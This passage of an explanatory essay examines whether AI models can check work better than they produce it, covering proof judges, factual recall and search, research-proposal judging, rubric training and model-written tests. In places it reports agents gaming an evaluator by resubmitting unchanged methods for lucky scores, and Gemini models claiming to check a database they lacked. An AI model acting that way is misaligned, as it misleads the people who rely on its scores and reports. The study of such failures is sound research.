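Iyengar found a similar pattern when eight model judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single judge accepted a wrong answer about 51% of the time, so if the judges' errors were independent, six or more would have accepted the same wrong answer only about 15% of the time. The answers came from older Llama models, and the problems had definite final answers, so the rate may be very different for proofs by current models.

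When judges share mistakes, taking more votes can even make the accepted answers less reliable. Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of candidates are correct. Judges always accept 90% of the correct candidates and always reject the other 10%. Of the wrong candidates, 40% are obvious and fool a judge 5% of the time, while the other 60% are deceptive and fool a judge 75% of the time.

A single vote therefore accepts a wrong candidate with probability 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.47. With a majority of many votes, the obvious ones almost never pass and the deceptive ones almost always do, so the probability rises to 0.6. For 1,000 candidates, this gives:

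| | One vote | Majority of many votes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted, out of 400 | 360 | 360 |
| Wrong candidates accepted, out of 600 | 282 | 360 |
| Precision ceiling | 0.56 | 0.50 |

More votes give a better estimate of what most judges think, but here most judges are wrong about the deceptive candidates.

Voting can also help even when it accepts more wrong candidates. Suppose instead that every correct candidate has a 60% chance of passing each vote. A single vote accepts 240 of the 400, and a majority of many votes accepts nearly all, which raises the ceiling from 0.46 to 0.53. In general, voting lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

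Iyengar's data include both outcomes. On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, but the average hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine votes raised the ceiling on 86% of problems, and the average rose from 0.57 to 0.64. A developer would need to test the judges on labelled examples to know which outcome to expect. OSVerify's voting baseline also stopped improving on First Proof, where it rejected 36% of wrong solutions with both 16 and 64 votes.

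### Requiring every judge to agree

DeepSeek's search required a proof to pass every analysis, a much stricter rule than a majority vote. In Iyengar's example, a deceptive candidate has only a 10% chance of passing all eight votes, so requiring unanimity would let through only about 36 wrong candidates and raise the ceiling to 0.91. But if correct candidates passed each vote only 60% of the time, just seven of the 400 would pass all eight, and the ceiling would fall to 0.16. Unanimity works only if judges accept correct candidates much more consistently than wrong ones.

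In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for a system that the chip company NVIDIA entered in the 2026 IMO. The system follows DeepSeek's method closely but leaves out the reward for self-assessment. Two specialised versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model, one trained on examples and one by reinforcement learning, each judge every proof eight times. The search accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 judgments.

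The researchers compared several rules on 300 proofs, many of them hard to judge. A jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) decided which proofs were correct.

| Judges | Favourable judgments needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
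| Example-trained version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strictest rule rejected most of the correct proofs, but this did limited harm because a rejected proof usually stayed in the pool, where the system could revise it or submit it if nothing better appeared. Accepting a wrong proof was worse because it ended the search for that problem.

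Combining the two trained versions helped because they made different mistakes. The example-trained version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them. The original model would have rejected only two.

Of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 judgments, 23 received full marks from the jury. One lost a mark for a minor formality. The other received zero because its argument used an invalid symmetry and a counterexample refuted its answer. Both trained versions and the original model had given this proof full marks in all 24 of their judgments. The jury also consisted of language models, so it could have missed errors in the 23 proofs it gave full marks.

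In the contest itself, the search stopped early on four problems after a proof passed the whole panel. The official graders gave those four proofs full marks and the proofs for the other two problems one point each. The system's total was 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The internal judges and the outside jury both estimated a total of about 32 because they gave the two weaker proofs too much credit, which Moshkov and colleagues call a "shared blind spot". The error was only two points, but adding the outside jury's models to the panel would probably not have removed it, since they made the same error.

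Changing how the graders look for errors may help more than adding votes. Nie and colleagues applied OSVerify to a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. OSVerify found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by Claude and GPT models had missed.

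## Factual questions, where checking needs the same knowledge

A grader can follow the steps of a proof, but the answer to a trivia question has no steps. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Burkina Faso and answers "Ouagadougou". Unlike a graph colouring, the word contains nothing the model could use to check it, so the model has to rely on its memory. If it doesn't know the capital, it can still reject an absurd answer such as "banana", but not another city in the region.

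### Filtering answers from memory

Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Each model again judged 128 of its own answers to every question, this time with one word, "Correct" or "Incorrect". The researchers scored each answer by the probability of "Correct" and kept the top fifth for each question. The last column of the table gives the change when the same models filtered their answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) in the same way.

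| Qwen-2 model | Natural Questions accuracy (%) | Change after filtering (points) | Change on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.5 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
| 7B | 29.1 | +0.8 | +4.7 |
| 72B | 41.5 | +0.3 | +2.4 |

On the factual questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one point at every size. None of the 17 other models gained a full point, and one lost 2.3 points under a different cutoff. Song and colleagues had expected this because, in their view, a model can answer a trivia question only if it learned the fact in training, and judging an answer requires knowing the same fact.

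In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether its own answers were true. On the HotpotQA question set, 54% of its verdicts were right. Only 41% of the answers were correct, so always replying "false" would have scored 59%. On the TriviaQA question set, 84% of its verdicts were right, while always replying "true" would have scored 86%.

ChatGPT's confidence still gave some indication of whether an answer was correct. It was more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one about 70% of the time. But those two answers usually belong to different questions, so the figure may mostly reflect which questions were easy for ChatGPT. Knowing which questions are easy can help a system decide when not to answer. It doesn't help the system pick the right answer from 128 attempts at the same question, which is the task Song and colleagues measured.

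### Recognition before recall

People often recognise a name they could not recall. Davidson and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They could not tell how often a real fact had appeared in a model's training text, so they invented 150 facts, including one that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them, from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The training text contained only statements. They then tested recall by asking what cures the disease, and recognition by asking whether a proposed cure was correct.

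There were three phases of training:

1. **Learning the facts.** Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. The gap usually closed with more training, but the smaller Phi model still had one at the end.
2. **Learning something else.** The researchers continued training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off well above it.
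3. **Changing the facts.** They replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models switched to the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to check, they confirmed both the new answer and the old one.

Both answers had appeared beside the same disease in training, and that was apparently enough for the models to accept both. No sentence stated that the old answer was now wrong. Real text often leaves out such corrections too. For example, a report of a new chief executive may not mention the previous one. The models still rejected Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, so they had not begun to accept it as a cure for everything. This was a fairly easy test, though, because they had already learned about malaria.

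Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. They made wrong candidates by altering the right ones, for example changing a basketball score by one to ten points. The table gives averages over the three kinds of fact, in per cent.

| Model | Recalled the right value | Accepted the right value | Rejected a wrong value |
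|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 71 | 54 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 | 49 | 29 |

Recall and recognition scores are not directly comparable, because random guessing gets half the recognition questions right but almost none of the recall questions. GPT 5.4 Nano recalled nothing and averaged 39% on recognition, which is worse than guessing, yet it has the largest gap between the two scores in the table. Davidson and colleagues therefore also report how far recognition exceeds the score from always giving the same verdict. GPT 5.4 scored 73% on recognition, against 50% for always giving the same verdict, which is a real advantage but smaller than the gap between its recognition and recall scores.

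The advantage depended on how widely a fact had been reported. The models could neither recall nor recognize the most obscure facts, such as old lottery draws, but could do both for recent values of the share index. Recognition helped most with facts between these extremes. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, GPT 5.4 accepts only the right score 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time and only the wrong one 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, which leaves the dispute unsettled.

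Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not improve its recall, which stayed at 45% of the values. The model accepted more of the right values (90%) but rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones (61%). These results are what one would expect if the values cannot be worked out by reasoning.

As with proof graders, different models make some of the same mistakes. Of the wrong basketball scores, 17% were accepted by both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

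### Why the two experiments disagree

Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap, the gain in accuracy from filtering a model's answers, was close to zero in their experiment, but Davidson and colleagues found that models were clearly better at recognising right answers than recalling them. One difference is where the candidate answers came from. In the first experiment, the model had to produce every candidate itself, so being able to recognise the right answer was no use if it never produced it. Its wrong answers were also ones that its memory made plausible, and it used the same memory to judge them. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer, and their wrong answers were mostly random alterations that the model had no particular reason to rate as likely.

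Davidson and colleagues also suggest that the facts in Natural Questions were common enough in training that models recall them as well as they recognize them. This cannot be true of all the facts, because even the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. The gap could still be near zero if each model knew some facts well and others not at all, with few in between. But accuracy rose from 6.5% to 41% across the four model sizes, so many facts must have gone from unknown to known, and at least one model should have been partway through learning a good number of them. The source of the candidates therefore probably matters too.

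The experiments also used different models and prompts, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. A better test would have one model judge both its own wrong answers and wrong answers supplied by a tester, on the same questions. The result with self-produced answers is more relevant to correcting errors, since a model in a self-critique loop has no one to suggest the right answer.

### Looking the answer up

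A model with a search engine doesn't have to rely on memory, because it can check its answer against a page that states the fact. In Gou and colleagues' CRITIC method, the model first answers from memory. It then writes a search query, reads an extract of up to 400 characters from the top result, criticises its answer using what it found, and writes a corrected one. It can search several times, and it stops after three corrections or when its answer no longer changes.

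The table gives the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the answer key, on 500 questions from each set. AmbigNQ is a version of Natural Questions that allows for ambiguous questions. In the column without search, the model had to make up the evidence itself.

| Question set | First answer | Corrected without search | Corrected with search | Searched while answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
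| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 52.0 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 63.7 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 39.1 |

Correction with search improved scores by 2 to 10 points, and most of that gain disappeared without the search engine. Search access was not the whole explanation, because ReAct (last column), which searches from the start, did worse on all three sets than answering first and checking afterwards. On TriviaQA, ReAct did much worse than using no search at all. A first answer from memory may give the model something specific to search for, and it keeps what the model already knew.

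For a simple fact, such as the capital of Burkina Faso, one web search both supplies the answer and confirms it, so checking is no easier than finding. Checking becomes much easier than finding when a question gives several clues and no obvious place to start. BrowseComp is a benchmark of about 1,200 such questions. In one, the task is to name a video game released in 1992, and the clues include that the first game in the series appeared in a famous record book and that the fifth was the first to have a Chinese dub. Finding the game may require going through many series, but someone who already has a title can check each clue with a short search.

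Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared finding answers with checking them on 100 BrowseComp questions. GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, used about 75 searches to find an answer and 18 to check one. With one attempt per question, it answered 16% correctly. With 32 attempts, at least one answer was correct on 67% of the questions, but the most common answer was correct on only 41%.

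The researchers then used the same model as a checker, prompting it to look up each condition and give a confidence score. With eight attempts, the most common answer was right 36% of the time. Weighting the votes by the checker's confidence raised accuracy to 45% and took about 100 more searches per question. Increasing the attempts from 8 to 32 without a checker took about 560 more searches per question and raised accuracy to only 41%. A model can therefore check its own factual answers usefully if it can look things up.

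GLM-4.5 scored 19% with a single attempt and 54% with more attempts and repeated checks. The best system in the study scored 69%. It used Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for long searches, to find the answers. Tongyi scored 43% by itself but was a poor checker, so Zeng and colleagues used GLM-4.5 to check the answers, even though it was much worse at finding them. These scores date from October 2025, and current models probably score much higher. The test had 100 questions, so the scores could also be off by several points.

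The advantage was smaller on easier questions. On GAIA, a more general test of AI assistants, GLM-4.5 used 17 searches to find an answer and 11 to check it. On the xbench-DeepSearch benchmark, finding and checking were about equally hard, and the researchers left the checker out.

### When the source is missing or wrong

Gou and colleagues examined a sample of HotpotQA answers that still counted as wrong after correction with search. In 12%, the model had reasonably declined to answer because it found too little evidence. In 10%, the first answer had been right and the correction made it wrong. In another 7%, the model made false statements or misread the evidence. Almost half were not clearly wrong, because the answer key was ambiguous, mistaken or out of date.

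Search results also help less when they are read badly. In the BrowseComp experiments, a second model read the search results and passed on the relevant parts. When Zeng and colleagues replaced this second model with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.5's score fell from 19% to 12%, even though the number of searches was similar.

If the page itself is wrong, the loop rejects correct answers and steers the model towards the page's error, much as a plan validator does when its domain model is faulty. Further searches may not help, since other pages may have copied the mistake. An old page can also confirm an answer that is no longer right. Neither CRITIC nor the BrowseComp study planted false pages, so their results don't show how often this would happen. Davidson and colleagues did not test search, but they point out that models write a growing share of the text that a search returns. A model's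 search could then return its own false claim, which would look like confirmation.

A model with no source to check may still give a verdict as if it had checked one. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, Gemini models often wrote that they were checking a database, although they apparently had no access to one. One printed reply states that the model has no database of lottery results, then accepts the numbers anyway on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate. GPT 5.4 Nano declined most requests to recall the more obscure facts, but no model declined to judge a proposed answer.

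## Research proposals and writing, which have no agreed checker

An essay has no answer key, unlike a trivia question, whose answer is right or wrong even if the model cannot tell which. Judging an essay takes *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people can use but cannot fully put into words. Kambhampati observes that without a sound checker to expose bad critiques, people can more easily mistake a language model for a critic as good as any other. He compares the model to a fitness instructor who confidently criticises Christopher Nolan's films.

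A short program could expose GPT-4's false criticisms of graph colourings, but no program can show that a model is wrong when it says the second half of an essay loses focus. A writer who revises the essay and prefers the new version may credit the criticism, although a second attempt might have been better without it. Reports that self-critique works on such tasks are therefore weak evidence unless someone who took no part in the writing or revision judges the results.

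Research also depends partly on tacit knowledge. Two studies from August 2026 tested models on AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One study scored every idea by experiment, while the other relied only on expert opinion.

### Research with a score to improve

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents train small open models to stop misbehaving. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated this loop:

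1. It read a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of the results so far.
2. It chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it, before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.
4. The agent's program trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result.

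On each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Language models graded some of the benchmarks, so the evaluator was not an exact checker.

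The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This test matters because a loop can overfit to the score it optimises. When the researchers gave the agents only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods. Anthropic's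 *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a larger difference for deception, where agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 20% is probably an average over the human ideas, because the paper's chart shows that the best of them closed at least half the gap.

An agent with a fast evaluator can try all of its ideas, so it does not need to know in advance which ones are good. This may be why agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own starting point.

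The loop also had the usual weakness of repeated attempts against an imperfect checker. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard by chance, though none became a reported result.

### Choosing between proposals

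In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge a research idea before anyone tries it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. One proposal was to measure whether an AI system can attack a monitoring system more easily if it can observe side effects such as delays.

Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if, after the discussion, one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the label. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals in the benchmark.

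They then asked 19 models which proposal in each pair the expert preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. The others, including Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the successful training experiments, all scored within the range expected from guessing. The estimated score for human experts was 77%.

Even Fable 5's score is weak evidence of an ability to judge proposals. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a standard error of about five percentage points, so the best of 19 guessing models could easily score close to 60%. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of a modest ability. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, according to the discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong.

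These figures imply that Fable 5 agreed with the experts on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. That is well below chance, which suggests that it consistently judged proposals by different criteria from the experts. The scoring guide said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

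### How far expert labels can serve as the truth

Researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% of the time afterwards, so one expert's opinion on an ordinary pair was almost no help in predicting another's. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and to roughly 80% when the scores also differed by at least two points. The 77% therefore describes clear cases that the researchers had selected for confidence.

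Even the selected labels must include some mistakes. Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, and that the labeller and a second researcher each identify it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87, so roughly one label in eight would be wrong and a perfect judge would score about 87%. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, they can agree more often than they are right, and the labels would be less than 87% accurate. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may well share some beliefs.

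In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that the researchers could talk to each other but the models could not. The person who replied accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

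### Why the experts disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to classify the reasons for disagreement. Most fall into three groups, each a different obstacle to building a checker.

In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. One researcher may prefer a risky study of a major problem, while another prefers a safe study of a minor one. No experiment can decide between them because they have no agreed standard, so a checker would have to adopt somebody's priorities.

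In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. They could agree on a standard for these cases, but applying it requires doing the research, which is slow or expensive. The human proposals that served as models for the benchmark assumed a four-month project with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Carrying out all 50 proposals could cost $3 million in computing alone. By comparison, each training method in the other study took half an hour to test.

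One way to avoid that cost is to wait to see what other people do. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked models for proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This standard takes a year to apply to a new proposal, and it penalises a good idea that nobody pursued. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, but citations also take time to accumulate and partly measure popularity.

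Other disagreements were simple mistakes. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases and did not know of relevant earlier work in 9%. The judge had the standard and the evidence but did not apply them reliably. Models have this problem too. Merely swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

A model may make errors on this benchmark because it has different priorities from the experts, expects different experimental results, or has misread the text. Its score does not show which of these caused the errors. The two August studies therefore do not establish that models can do research but lack judgement. They also are not directly comparable, because one measured the best result after many trials and the other measured agreement with an opinion before any trial.

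Models can make good research decisions when they see the results of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. It measured how much compute a model needed to match the best human expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert, although the estimate is uncertain and the advantage could be as small as 15%. Because the models were given the problems, the study did not test whether they can choose problems worth solving.

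A measurable target still requires human judgement, because someone has to decide what to measure. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research runs at Arcadia Impact in which the agents' scores were often a poor measure of what the task was meant to achieve. People who read the agents' long logs also often formed wrong impressions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

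### Rubrics as substitute checkers

People who cannot define a good story can still list some of what they look for, such as a clear plot and believable characters. This list is called a *rubric*. A language model can judge a story against each item, and developers can use its judgments to train another model. The result depends on whether the rubric covers what matters and whether the judge applies it well.

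In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write stories that scored well on a fixed rubric. The rubric score rose steadily to nearly its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve when another model compared them with the originals. The trained model repeated phrases more often, and a few of its stories contained stray non-English text.

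Their alternative, RcRL, changes both the question the judge answers and the rubric itself during training:

1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories on one criterion, such as plot.
3. Each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. A story that beats five of them gets 5/7, or about 0.71.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write stories like those with above-average rewards.
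5. After every 100 training steps, the researchers add another criterion. The newest one counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

With four criteria, for example, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the other three have 1/6 each. Comparing stories avoids the problem of a maximum score, because the judge must still choose between two good stories.

The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained models on one criterion at a time, overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell, even though performance on that criterion kept improving. Each criterion helped until the model began to satisfy it at the expense of everything else.

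The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original model, in per cent.

| Judge | Test | Fixed rubric | RcRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | FictionBench | 57.5 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Creative Writing V3 | 61.1 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Creative Writing V3 | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Creative Writing V3 | 53.9 | 65.4 |
| Three professional annotators | 500 pairs each | – | 70.5 |

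The human result matters most because the annotators had no part in the training. It is good evidence that a model's own judgements can improve its writing, even without a sound checker. All three annotators chose the same story in 70.8% of comparisons, so pairs of annotators agreed about 81% of the time. The safety researchers agreed far less often before their discussions, though differences between a small model's stories may be easier to see.

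The annotators did not compare RcRL with training on a fixed rubric, so their verdicts don't show how much the changing rubric contributed. GPT-5.2's verdicts suggest that much of the improvement came from pairwise comparison. A model trained with comparisons but a fixed rubric won 69.6% of the time on FictionBench, against 73.9% with the full method. Verdicts also depended on how the judge was asked. Claude preferred RcRL's stories in direct comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original model's (40.0 against 40.8).

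Motwani and colleagues also applied the method to HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. RcRL improved on the original model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Here the changing rubric mattered more than the comparisons, since RcRL without comparisons still gained 13.4%. The researchers suggest this is because health criteria are more concrete. A judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects more easily than whether a story has a clear plot. However, they based their 13 training criteria on HealthBench's own marking rubrics, so the gains partly reflect training for that test.

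### When a model writes the checker

Motwani and colleagues wrote their criteria by hand, but developers increasingly ask models to write rubrics, answer keys and unit tests as well. This requires a different skill from judging one answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, using tasks where a program could determine the truth.

In one task, the model received a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit the rule. The researchers scored both methods with F1, which is 1 for a perfect set and falls with each word wrongly left out or included. If five words fit the rule and the model lists three of them and nothing else, F1 is 2 × 3/(3 + 5) = 0.75.

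As Qwen2.5 models increased in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the listing score from 0.26 to 0.48, but a gap between the two remained. The models scored about 0.99 when asked to write each rule as a short program, so they understood the rules but had difficulty producing the complete set.

The same weakness caused false rejections in programming. Models achieved F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 when judging whether a given program was correct, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19–42% of correct programs. The tests often checked for behaviour the task had never specified. A model trained against such tests will miss rewards for many correct solutions.

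Omissions from a checker, such as an answer key, are also hard to find by reading it, because the reviewer has to think of what is missing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models reviewing answer keys detected planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, its gap between judging and listing almost disappeared on the word lists. On test suites, reasoning narrowed the gap for a Claude Opus model but did not help GPT-5.1.

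A more dependable remedy was to run each test suite on a program known to be correct, and discard the suite if it rejected that program. This cut the rate of false rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the suites. The researchers recovered many of the others by running a correct program on the model's test inputs and replacing the wrong expected outputs with that program's outputs. The repaired suites still caught about 94% of wrong programs, so the models' test inputs were good, but their expected outputs were often wrong.

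Neither remedy works fully for essays or research proposals, which have no reference program to run. A model-written rubric may leave out a kind of merit, just as an answer key leaves out a word, and good work with that merit would then score too low. The nearest equivalent to the correct program is a set of essays or past proposals that experts admire. A developer could discard any rubric that gives them low scores, but this would catch only the omissions that affect those examples, and an original proposal may be good in a way that none of them is.

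## The dispute over whether checking is easier in general

People who hope to delegate research and other hard-to-judge work to AI often appeal to the principle that checking work is generally easier than doing it. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short post on LessWrong, disputes this. Its author argues that the intuition comes from problems in NP, which are by definition the ones whose solutions are easy to check, and this would make the principle circular.

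The author's counterexample concerns computer programs. A program *halts* if it eventually stops. Anyone can write one that halts, such as one that only prints "hello", but no program can correctly determine whether every possible program halts. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a general test for halting would settle that conjecture and many others.

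### Finding an instance and deciding a property

In this example, the writer can choose any halting program, but the checker has to be right about every program. In complexity theory, however, the finder and the checker start from the same question, such as whether a particular graph can be coloured with three colours. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the commenters, pointed out that checking in that case cannot be harder than finding, because the checker can always ignore the proposed solution and run the finder's method.

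Another commenter suggested semiprimes as a better example. A semiprime is the product of exactly two primes, such as 8,633, which is 89 × 97. The number 8,671 looks similar but is the product of three primes, 13 × 23 × 29. A computer can make a semiprime hundreds of digits long almost instantly by multiplying two large primes. Recognising one is much harder, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to identify a semiprime without its factors. John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), describes recovering large prime factors as practically impossible.

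The difficulty disappears if whoever made the semiprime also provides its two prime factors, which they had from the start. The factors serve as a witness, because the checker can quickly multiply them and test that each is prime.

Programs that halt also have a witness, the number of steps they take to stop, which a checker can confirm by running the program for that long. This number may be impractically large. Programs that run forever have no general witness of this kind. The halting result rules out an exact checker but still allows a sound one, which never accepts a program that runs forever. For example, a checker that runs every program for a million steps and accepts those that stop is sound, but it wrongly rejects programs that take longer to halt.

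### Refusing unclear cases

The main objector in the comments compared the halting problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and check. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the buyer can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, a buyer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back. Another commenter added that the buyer can demand a proof with the program and refuse any proof that is too hard to follow.

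This strategy accepts false rejections in order to avoid false acceptances. It works well if the seller can easily produce a clearer version, and secure software shows when that is possible. Suppose a contractor delivers this function for showing a website's public pages:

```
def read_page(name):
    return open("/site/pages/" + name).read()
```

A visitor who asks for `about.html` gets the right page. But `..` means "go up one folder", so a visitor who asks for `../private/keys.txt` gets a private file. That input is a witness that the function is insecure, and anyone can confirm it by running the function once. No single input can show that the function is secure, because that claim covers every possible input.

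The buyer can refuse this function and insist on one that opens only files from a fixed list:

```
PAGES = {"about": "about.html", "contact": "contact.html"}

def read_page(name):
    return open("/site/pages/" + PAGES[name]).read()
```

Whatever the visitor types, this version can open only two files. The claim still covers every input, but now it has a short proof. Websites use the same strategy when they let users write in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, instead of HTML. One commenter noted that harmless HTML is easy to write, but it is hard to verify that a given piece of HTML is harmless. This strategy limits what users can do, and few large programs are simple enough for a buyer to check in full this way.

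### Adversaries and named flaws

The post's author replied that the seller may be an adversary who looks for work that will fool both the checker and the buyer, such as code that looks clear but contains a trick. The author also thought that everyday experience is misleading because people mostly outsource work whose results they can judge. In the author's view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss problems. If missing one meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review.

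The objector answered that under such a threat nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. This is a good answer when an occasional missed flaw is tolerable and a cheat who is caught faces serious consequences, but it does not help a buyer who cannot survive a single missed flaw.

On software, the objector conceded that verifying that arbitrary code is secure is much harder than writing secure code. The defender has to search all of the code for a flaw that an attacker may have hidden in one place. But a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm, as with `../private/keys.txt`, and other AI systems can do the searching. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, also argued in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it is easier to judge whether a reported bug is real than to find it. OSVerify's results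 on proofs support this, though its validator could not catch errors that its proposer had missed.

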